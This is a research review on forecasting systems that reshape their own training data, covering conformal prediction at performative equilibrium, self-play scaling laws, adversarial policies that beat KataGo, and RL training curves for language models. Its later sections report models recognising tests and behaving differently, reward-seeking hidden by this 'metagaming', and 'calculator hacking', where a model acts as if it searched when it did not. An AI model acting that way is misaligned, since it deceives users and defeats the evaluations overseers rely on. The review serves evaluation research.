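A developer who retrains the whole model may want to know how reliable its predictions will be at the performatively stable point, where further retraining leaves the model unchanged. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) asks when a conformal guarantee can hold there.

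The measure of the data's reaction is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The sensitivity L is the most this distance can grow per unit of distance between two predictors. Coverage is the probability of an event, so it can't change by more than the total variation distance.

Suppose a developer stops retraining at a predictor within distance ε of the stable one and calibrates it on fresh data from that predictor's deployment. Its coverage on the stable predictor's data is then at least the target minus Lε, which is 88% for a target of 90%, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04. On the data that the current predictor produces, coverage is at least the target for any L, as long as the developer leaves the predictor in place and people's reactions don't change. The difficulties below concern forecasts about a stable point that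 the system hasn't reached.

If L is 1 or more, no procedure with a limited number of samples can guarantee both coverage at the stable point and a prediction set that rules out at least one outcome. The proof uses two environments that look almost the same. In both, the predictor announces a probability θ that some event will happen. The actual probability in the first environment is θ + ε, capped at 1 − ε. In the second, it is θ − ε, but never less than ε.

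If ε = 0.0005 and the predictor announces 50%, the event happens 50.05% of the time in the first environment and 49.95% in the second. A thousand observations cannot distinguish the two. But the stable forecasts are 99.95% in the first and 0.05% in the second, so the prediction set "it will happen" is almost always right at one stable point and almost always wrong at the other. Only the set "it will happen or it won't" is safe in both. A larger sample doesn't help, because for any sample size there is an ε small enough to keep the environments indistinguishable.

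This result describes the worst case, which develops rather slowly. Even with unlimited data in each round, a predictor that starts at 50% would need about 1,000 retrainings to reach either stable point. Until then, a forecast for the next round would be very accurate.

Many environments with L above 1 are also harmless. Suppose the event has a probability of 75% if θ is below 0.1 and 95% if θ is above 0.2, and the probability rises linearly in between. Then L is 2, but retraining reaches 95% within two rounds from any start, and the set "it will happen" has 95% coverage there. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no single method works in all environments where L is at least 1, though they sometimes write, more strongly, that informative sets are impossible in such environments.

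Their result is also consistent with Perdomo's theorem, which guarantees calibrated forecasts no matter how strongly people react to them. A forecaster who announces about 50% can be calibrated if the event happens half the time, but any prediction set that leaves out either outcome will then be wrong half the time.

### The cost of feedback below the limit

When L is below 1, informative guarantees become possible but may require many more samples. Suppose the event's probability is a + Lθ, so the stable forecast is a/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, the stable probability is 85% if a = 0.085 and 90% if a = 0.090. The set "it will happen" therefore meets a 90% coverage target only in the second case. But whichever predictor the developer deploys, the event's probability differs by only half a percentage point between the two cases, which makes them hard to tell apart from data.

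Reducing the standard error to half of that gap takes about 40,000 observations. If the environments differed by the full five points, 400 would be enough. In general, feedback magnifies an error in a by 1/(1 − L), and the required sample size grows with the square of the precision needed, so it grows as 1/(1 − L)². Compared with no feedback, this means 4 times as many samples at L = 0.5, about 11 times as many at 0.7 and 100 times as many at 0.9. For smooth, strongly convex losses with similar curvature in all directions, Mahrous and Di Pietro give a retraining method that achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. It averages the later models and then calibrates the average on fresh data.

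They also claim that retraining over a finite set of models works whenever L is below 1, with a penalty of up to 1/(1 − L)³. The proof seems to have a gap. Suppose the only available models predict probabilities of 0, 1/2 or 1, the loss is the squared error, and the event has probability 0.95 − 0.9θ when the deployed model predicts θ, so that L is 0.9. The model that predicts 1/2 is stable. After the model that predicts 0 is deployed, the event happens 95% of the time and the best fit is 1. After the model that predicts 1 is deployed, it happens 5% of the time and the best fit is 0. Retraining that starts from 0 or 1 therefore alternates between them and never reaches the stable model. A prediction set with 95% coverage after the last deployment would have only 50% at the stable point. A finer grid of models would shrink the cycle, so the claim needs some condition on the grid's spacing.

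L also depends on how one measures the distance between predictors. Mahrous and Di Pietro consider a bank that lends to everyone above a cutoff score, where L is the effect of a loan on the probability of default times the density of applicants near the cutoff. Suppose that a loan changes this probability by 20 percentage points and that, on a scale from 0 to 1, half of all applicants have scores in a band 0.1 wide around the cutoff. Then the density there is 5 and L is 1. If the bank expresses the same scores on a scale from 300 to 850, the density is 550 times smaller and L is about 0.002, so a change of units has apparently turned an impossible problem into an easy one.

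The loss of coverage, Lε, doesn't depend on the units of θ, because when a change of units shrinks L, ε grows by the same factor. But 1/(1 − L)² does depend on them. In the proofs, θ is a predicted probability on a scale from 0 to 1, so L = 1 means that the actual probability can move as far as the predicted one. A developer who wants to use the limit of L = 1, or the hundredfold increase at L = 0.9, first has to find a comparable scale, and there is no obvious one for the weights of a neural network.

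The experiments mostly confirm the mathematics in simple settings. In a simulation with normally distributed outcomes and L from 0 to 0.7, the sample needed to bring coverage within two points of the target was about 107/(1 − L)² + 97. By this fit, L = 0.7 requires about 6 times as many samples as no feedback, less than the 11 times given by the factor 1/(1 − L)² alone. At L = 1, in the two nearly identical environments, the retraining method failed in about 74% to 100% of runs at sample sizes from 100 to 100,000. With 5,000 or more samples, it failed in every run, almost always by returning both outcomes.

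Mahrous and Di Pietro also used real applicants' data to simulate borrowers who change their features in response to a credit model. Coverage of intervals calibrated on old data fell well below 90% as borrowers responded more strongly. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage near 90%, but the intervals were noticeably wider. Lenders can follow the advice to calibrate after deployment without knowing L, although the guarantee for the stable point depends on knowing it.

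The table lists what each method requires and whether an agent that produces its own training data can meet the condition.

| Method | What the forecaster must know | What it guarantees | Does a self-training agent meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | That calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable | Target coverage, averaged over calibration sets and new cases | Only while the agent is frozen and its tasks come from the same source |
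| Weighted conformal prediction | How much more common each input has become; outcomes given inputs stay fixed | Target coverage on the new mix of inputs | If the agent is frozen and the new mix is known |
| Conformal prediction for feedback covariate shift | How the training data determine the choice of new inputs; outcomes given inputs stay fixed | Target coverage for the inputs that the model selects | For outcomes it cannot affect, such as a protein's brightness; not for its own success at a task |
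| Multistep version | The selection probabilities in every round; outcomes given inputs stay fixed | Target coverage in each round, with exact weights | As in the row above, but exact weights soon cost too much to compute |
| Performative Risk Control | A safe starting threshold and an upper limit on how strongly losses react to the threshold | Expected loss within a limit in every round, with high probability | Not if it retrains while the threshold changes |
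| Conformal prediction at the stable point | That L is below 1 on a suitable scale and that retraining comes close to a stable model | Coverage at the stable point within Lε of the target | Unproven for neural networks, which may have no stable point |

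## What can be forecast about agents trained by self-play?

None of the methods in the previous section can forecast how strong an agent will become by playing against itself, because training is supposed to change its results. Researchers have tried something simpler. They train many agents with different amounts of computation ("compute"), fit a curve to the agents' strength and extrapolate it. Most of this work uses the training method of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. The method repeats four steps:

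1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A tree search uses the network to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The agent plays both sides of many games in this way.
4. The network trains on these games to predict the search's choice of move and the eventual winner.

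Every improvement in the network changes the next round of data in two ways. Better players reach different positions (covariate shift), and the likely winner from a given position changes because both sides now play the rest of the game differently (concept shift). *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the result as a natural curriculum from easy examples to hard ones. Last month's games are therefore of little use for predicting the games an agent will play next month, but the relation between compute and strength can still be regular.

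### Elo ratings

An agent's results depend on its opponent, so researchers usually measure strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If players i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the expected score of player i is

E_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating would change no forecast.

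Elo forecasts are accurate only if a single number per player is enough to predict every pairing. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula implies that A beats C at 9 to 1. Suppose instead that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and C beats A 90% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, each agent wins half its games, so the three ratings are equal and the forecast for every pairing is 50%. More games would make the ratings more precise but would not correct these forecasts.

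### Strength and compute

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-type agents on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and training used up to about 10^12 operations on the smallest and 10^17 on the largest. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents during training and rated them by playing them against one another, but the snapshots came from an average of fewer than 30 training runs per board size.

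Between random and perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of compute rose by about 500 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Jones says that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, though his fitted slope implies about 70%. The rule stops applying once both agents play perfectly.

Jones also found that each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. When he fitted the curve only to the smaller boards, it accurately predicted results on the larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as he added more small boards to the fit. He already had the results for the larger boards, so this was a test on held-out data rather than a forecast.

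Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar trends in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. They trained networks with hidden layers 4 to 256 neurons wide, repeating each configuration six times from different random starting points, and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. These agents seem to include snapshots from different stages of the same runs, so there were fewer independent runs than agents.

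They express the trend as a power law. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a player's strength, and a player's expected score is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If the rating rises by 400α points for every tenfold increase in compute, strength is proportional to compute raised to the power α. An agent with k times its opponent's compute then has an expected score of k^α/(1 + k^α). The table gives the expected scores for the fitted exponents.

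| Game | Exponent for compute | Expected score with 2 times the compute | Expected score with 10 times the compute | Exponent for network size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.25 | 70% | 95% | not fitted |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 0.88 |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 0.87 |

The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago are almost identical, although a player chooses among at most 7 moves per turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. The exponent for Hex is more than twice as large. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, which may come from the game or from the design of the networks. A forecaster who used the Connect Four exponent for Hex would have badly underestimated the benefit of compute, so a forecast for a new game needs at least some small training runs on that game.

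Jones's curve describes the best agent at each level of compute, and a developer who trains only one agent may get a weaker one. In Connect Four and Pentago, averaging over six runs gave nearly the same exponents as picking the best run, so the trend also holds for a typical run.

Agents trained in the same way might share habits that distort their ratings. To check for this, Neumann and Gros rated the Connect Four agents again, using only their games against a perfect-playing program weakened by varying amounts. The exponent for network size hardly changed, so the trend held against some opponents that self-play had not produced. None of those opponents, however, was designed to exploit a particular agent's weaknesses.

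A different measure of skill was not useful for forecasting. The researchers collected positions from random games of Connect Four and used the perfect program to label them. Larger networks were hardly better than small ones at predicting the winner from these positions, and beyond a certain size they got worse, even though they were much stronger players. Competent players rarely reach the positions that random play produces, so misjudging those positions may not make them lose.

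These trends may not extend to harder games. In Connect Four and Pentago, the best network size for a given amount of compute grew as compute to the power of about 0.62, or roughly fourfold for every tenfold increase in compute. If the same trend held in Go and chess, AlphaZero's network would have been up to a hundred times too small for the compute its developers used on it. Neumann and Gros did not test this, and Go and chess differ in size and rules from the games they studied. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) also warns that the trends may not carry over to them.

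### Why the trends might hold, and two games where they broke

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked for an explanation in how often agents encounter each position. They ranked positions from most to least common and found that the frequency of the nth position was roughly proportional to 1/n^a, with a between 0.8 and 1.0. This pattern, called Zipf's law, also describes word frequencies in a language. If a were 1, the hundredth most common position would occur one hundredth as often as the most common.

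Agents of different sizes produced similar curves, and so did players who moved at random. The pattern seems to come from the rules of the game, since every game branches from the same starting position. As an agent improves, the positions it encounters change, but the shape of their distribution changes little.

This could produce a smooth scaling law, according to a theory of language models in which a network learns common tasks first and each task takes up a fixed amount of its capacity. A larger network learns more tasks, but each additional task matters less because it is rarer.

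The evidence for this theory in AlphaZero is mixed. Connect Four agents judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common ones occur early in the game and are much harder to solve by search. When Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the agents chose moves, the exponent of the frequency curve and the scaling exponent changed together. But the relation between the two exponents was not linear, although the theory predicts that it should be, and accuracy declined gradually with rarity instead of dropping sharply as the theory expects. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that they have no complete theory connecting the frequency of positions to Elo ratings.

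In checkers and Oware, an African game in which players capture seeds, agents' ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Extrapolating from the small and medium networks would have led to the wrong forecast that the largest ones would be rated higher still. Agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings in Oware, so perfect play was not the limit, at least in that game.

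Neumann and Gros first saw this in Oware in 2022 and suspected that it was caused by the format in which the network received the board. Their 2024 explanation is that pieces leave the board in both games, which leads many different matches to the same few endings. These endings are among the most common positions in the training data, and in Oware, larger networks judged them better but judged openings worse. The largest network's error on openings fell at first, then rose late in training.

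Self-induced concept shift may be the reason. The winner of a nearly finished game hardly depends on how well the agents play, so the correct prediction for an ending stays the same throughout training. The correct prediction for an opening changes as the agent improves, and a network that is fitting endings may not adjust to those changes quickly enough. Neumann and Gros call this mechanism hypothetical and note that removing late positions from the training data isn't enough to solve the problem.

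### Cycles in self-play

An agent that trains against its latest version learns to beat that version. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that self-play relies on the new version also beating all the earlier ones, which doesn't hold in rock-paper-scissors. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns paper, the third learns scissors and the fourth learns rock again. Each new version beats the one before it, but the fourth is no better than the first.

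Elo ratings can make such a cycle look like progress. Suppose that version 2 beats version 1 in 90% of games, version 3 beats version 2 in 90%, and version 1 beats version 3 in 90%. A developer who tests each version only against the previous one would see the rating rise by 382 points each time. From these ratings, the developer would forecast that version 3 beats version 1 in 98.8% of games, but version 3 wins only 10%.

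One remedy is to train each new version against an equal mix of all past versions. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses the best reply to this mix eventually uses the three moves equally often, and no opponent has an advantage against that long-run average. But each version still plays a single move, which an opponent can learn to beat. As with Farina and Perdomo's mixtures of models, the guarantee applies to the whole sequence, not to the last version.

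Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three methods that train against populations of past agents. One of their two test games was Colonel Blotto, in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. The final agent from self-play did worse than the populations in both games. When the researchers kept every version from self-play and treated them as a population, self-play slightly outperformed two of the three methods in Blotto but remained the worst in the other game. So much of self-play's disadvantage in Blotto came from discarding old versions.

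Both test games are full of cycles, but most games that people play may be easier to forecast. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that cycles are common among mediocre strategies and become rare near the top. The paper proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, all of them weak. If the proposal is right, ratings should be most reliable for the strongest agents.

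"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested how population size affects training, using about 1,000 agents per game, generated by search programs with different settings. The experiment simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with an agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies. Above a critical size, populations reached the strongest strategy in almost all the real games. In an artificial game made only of cycles, no population was large enough. No practical method can calculate the critical size for a large game in advance.

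A test like this can find only the cycles that pass through the sampled agents. Balduzzi and colleagues had already warned that an agent that seems simply worse than another may belong to a cycle nobody has fully observed.

### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, is part of a cycle in which it beats human amateurs, they beat an adversarial agent, and that agent beats KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent, which was trained specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Because the agent loses to amateurs, any rating based on ordinary games would give it almost no chance against KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo, at a setting where the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

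The adversary wins because KataGo misevaluates the safety of certain ring-shaped groups of stones. When it lost this way, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the group. Its forecasts were much more accurate in games against itself, the kind it was trained on.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary trained. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but even with ten million search steps per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

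Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, but it had never played against either before. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other people used the same weakness to beat several other programs.

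KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions of this kind. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used little search. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo used much more search.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. The first defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer trained only on its own games. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each program.

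| Program | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer, no defence | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries exploited variants of the same weakness, which a human player can easily learn to avoid. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network and won 91% of games against it, though only when KataGo used less search. The vision transformer also lost, so the original architecture probably wasn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that adversaries exploit. They haven't shown this directly, and other ways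 of training against many different opponents might avoid the problem. The latest network they tested dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to current versions of KataGo.

### Which forecasts held

Forecasts of agents' average strength at larger amounts of compute held in Hex, Connect Four and Pentago. Strength was measured against opponents from the same kind of training and, in Connect Four, also against weakened versions of a perfect player. Even these forecasts can fail when networks grow beyond the fitted range, as they did in Checkers and Oware. In Go, a program far stronger than any human failed to beat a weak opponent trained to exploit it, contrary to the forecast.

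A larger sample of ordinary games would not have corrected that forecast. If KataGo played 1,000 independent games against itself without misjudging a ring-shaped group, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of games with such an error would be about 0.3%. That limit applies only to opponents that play as KataGo does. An adversary that has learned to cause the error can do so in nearly every game.

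The defences supported the narrower forecast that a known adversary will stop winning once KataGo has trained against it. It may also be possible to forecast how much compute is needed to find a new attack. After the nine rounds of attack and defence, a separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the defended program's compute to win 81% of games at 512 search steps per move, but it won only 4% at 4,096 steps and stopped improving. The original adversary had quickly learned to win at higher settings. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how the compute needed for an attack grows with the amount of defensive training, much as Jones measured how strength grows with compute.

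## How well do training curves predict language models trained on their own answers?

Many language models now go through reinforcement learning on a fixed list of prompts, such as maths problems. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a checking program or a second model scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next round of answers. The prompts stay the same while the answers change, so this is self-induced concept shift with almost no covariate shift. Scores are also easier to interpret than in board games, because the prompts don't get harder as the model improves.

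In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained models mainly on maths problems whose answers a program can check. In their standard set-up, each update used 48 prompts with 16 answers per prompt. Each correct answer received a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1, and the algorithm subtracted the prompt's average reward from each. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is −0.5, so each correct answer counts as +1.5 and each wrong one as −0.5. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every answer counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

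An improving model therefore changes which prompts it can still learn from. The researchers' final recipe permanently drops a prompt once the model answers it correctly at least 90% of the time. The forecasts concern a separate, fixed set of 1,000 prompts.

### A curve for the pass rate

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict from the early part of a training run how well the same model would do after much more training. They fitted the formula

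R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the share of correct answers, C is the compute used so far and R_0 is the score at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each of the 1,000 held-out prompts 16 times, which gave one point for the fit. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), about one pass through the training prompts, because scores rise almost in a straight line during that time.

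The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and found that later scores stayed close to it. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and refitting on the whole run raised it only to 0.655. A power law, the usual choice for the initial training of language models, did much worse. It gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same half of the run, although the scores were levelling off near 0.65.

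These forecasts were easier than the doubling of compute suggests. The table shows how much of its total gain each model had made by the end of the fit, calculated from the published coefficients. Scout is a larger model from Meta.

| Run | Fit ended at | Forecast reached | Share of total gain at the end of the fit | Share at the end of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion model, standard batches | 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
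| 8-billion model, larger batches | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

In the longest run, the curve predicted a further rise of at most 3 percentage points. A forecaster who assumed no further improvement would have been off by about that much or less. The researchers could still use the fit to see that the run was nearly finished, whereas the power law wrongly implied that it was not. But a forecast made after 30% of the total gain would have been a harder test.

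Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way, and Khatri and colleagues use 0.02 as their margin of error. The choice of 1,000 prompts also adds some uncertainty. If the model always solved 60% of them and never solved the rest, the estimate of its accuracy on maths problems of this kind would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, however many answers it gave to each prompt. This error hardly affects a forecast for the same 1,000 prompts, because it shifts early and late scores together.

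The forecasts also apply only to recipes that stay stable. As training went on, answers often grew longer, and more of them were cut off at the length limit. When 10% to 15% were cut off, training at the standard batch size typically broke down and did not recover by itself. The researchers' starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version of the popular GRPO method after about 6,000. The share of answers cut off gives a better warning of a collapse than the sigmoid, which cannot forecast one because it can only rise towards its ceiling.

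Small changes to the training recipe can also move the ceiling. In one comparison, the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them computed slightly different probabilities for the same text, and using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A curve fitted before such a change is of little use for predicting the run after it.

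### Two curves that fit equally well

The sigmoid's ceiling is hard to estimate from a run that hasn't begun to level off, and most runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered only the early part of the curve. Shen, Li and colleagues found another predictor that can be measured before reinforcement learning starts, which is how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Models that did this better also scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the relation became more regular with more compute.

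Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a simpler curve on which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on maths problems in one run and on maths and coding problems in another. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point the total compute was nearly twice that of the first 200 steps.

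Both curves fitted the first 200 steps well, explaining about 85% to 99% of the variation in scores on each of five benchmarks. The table shows what the published coefficients imply for one benchmark, the 2024 AIME maths competition, with compute measured in training steps.

| Training problems | Actual score at step 200 | Sigmoid at step 200 | Log-linear curve at step 200 | Sigmoid at step 350 | Log-linear curve at step 350 |
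|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 33.1% | 33.7% | 33.8% | 36.0% | 38.2% |
| Maths and code | 46.2% | 44.7% | 47.3% | 45.5% | 54.9% |

For the second run, the two forecasts for step 350 differ by more than 9 points, although the actual score at step 200 was about midway between the curves. Later in training, the maths run followed the log-linear curve more closely. The run with maths and code levelled off, and the sigmoid better predicted its results on the maths and planning benchmarks, while the log-linear curve increasingly overestimated its scores. A forecaster could not have known from the early fit which curve to use for which run.

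Extrapolation worked best for maths and the average over all five benchmarks. It was less reliable for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues warn that a smooth average doesn't make the individual benchmarks predictable.

The fitted ceilings are even less reliable. For the run with maths and code, fitting a sigmoid to the same coding benchmark scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. For the maths run, the fitted ceiling on an easier maths benchmark was 100% only because the fit didn't allow anything higher.

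Cheng and colleagues also explain why both curves fit. In their mathematical model, an answer consists of a strategy and its execution, and training mainly makes successful strategies more likely. They prove that both curves approximate the resulting growth in scores if the fit covers a small enough part of it. The main text gives error bounds below 1% for ranges of up to 30 points, but the appendix gives 4.9% and 1.75% for one such range. Either way, the theory predicts that both curves will fit well over a short range, so a good fit there is hardly evidence for one over the other.

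### Gains in maths and losses elsewhere

Khatri and colleagues forecast scores on held-out problems from the training dataset. They also saw gains on other maths and coding tests, but a forecaster may care about tasks that have little to do with the training problems. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma, a model from Google, on the same maths problems and tested both on 18 benchmarks. The table gives their scores on some of these benchmarks, in percent, before and after training.

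| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Maths | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Calling software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| WildGuardTest | Refusing harmful requests | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

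Qwen and Gemma both improved at maths, but on planning and on tool use, one model improved and the other got worse. A forecast for Gemma based only on Qwen's results would have been wrong about the direction of both changes. Qwen's tool-use score fell partly because it had started to keep writing after a correct call. In one case it made the correct call, as it had before training, but then invented further exchanges and repeated the call, which made the answer wrong. Qwen also refused harmful requests less reliably after training only on maths.

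Even within maths, a better average can hide changes in rare outcomes. Cheng and colleagues had Qwen answer each AIME 2024 problem 1,024 times. Training raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 33%, but the number of problems solved at least once fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. The untrained model had solved one of the two lost problems only three times and the other only once, so the drop could easily be chance.

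### When the scorer is a model

A program that checks maths answers applies the same standard throughout training. Many tasks have no such program, so developers train a reward model on answers from earlier models to predict which answers people prefer. As the language model trains, its answers move away from the ones the reward model learned from. The updates favour answers that the reward model rates too highly, so the language model causes a covariate shift towards inputs on which the reward model's errors are large. The measured reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers eventually falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. The chatbot that learned to say goodbye because users gave hearts to farewells is a mild case.

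Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, that this decline can itself follow a curve. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its verdicts, so they could measure the "true" score at any time. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original one, a measure of how far apart their answer probabilities are. For reinforcement learning, the change in the true score was close to

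d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants that changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. The true score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If α/β is 3, the peak is at d = 7.4, and if it is 3.3, at d = 10. An error of 10% in this ratio therefore moves the predicted peak by about a third. Later work by Rafailov and colleagues in 2024 found a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

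A developer can use such a law only with some measurements of true quality, because the reward model's own scores don't show the decline. The "true" score in the 2022 experiments also came from a model, and using a model costs much less than asking people.

### Models that recognise a test

Forecasts of behaviour, such as how often a model deceives its users, usually come from tests written for the purpose. These forecasts are based on the assumption that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. The assumption fails if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

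Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how recognisable such tests are. They gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a second copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. For every kind of conventional test, the copy labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Often the format, such as an exam-style question, was enough to identify a test. GPT-5.2 itself reasoned about how it was being overseen, which the researchers call metagaming, in 62% to 76% of cases in two groups of alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations.

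Training can increase metagaming. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared earlier and later reinforcement-learning checkpoints in the line of OpenAI's o3 model. Metagaming rose between them, while visible signs of reward-seeking (behaviour aimed at pleasing whatever grades the model) stayed roughly flat. A forecaster extending that flat trend would have predicted little change in reward-seeking. But a test that doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning found more reward-seeking at the later checkpoint. The most plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that reward-seeking grew with training while metagaming hid the visible signs of it.

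If a model gets better at recognising tests during training, this can distort the trend in its measured behaviour. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of tests early in training and 80% later, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 4.5% to 1%, while the real rate stays at 5%. A forecast based on the measured rates would wrongly predict that the model will become safe.

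Correcting the measurements would require knowing how often the model recognises a test, including when it doesn't say so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few written remarks of this kind in its own tests, but treats the count as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Forecasts checked against real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by testing new models on real conversations. They cut off users' conversations with the previous model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the researchers ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations. On three measures of whether GPT-5.2 noticed a test, the rates in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

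The forecasts covered GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and even those used a method they had updated after the model's release. When a rate of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulations predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the simulations were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones.

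For GPT-5.4, however, a much simpler forecast did about as well as the simulations. Predicting that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model was more accurate for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the simulations were no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed. Among the 11 that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations were more accurate for 8. The simulations are worth running mainly when behaviour shifts, but a developer doesn't know beforehand whether it will.

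The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulation. The largest errors appeared there too, so they came mostly from differences between the simulated and real software. The change from the old model's conversations to the new model's would, on its own, have made predictions wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

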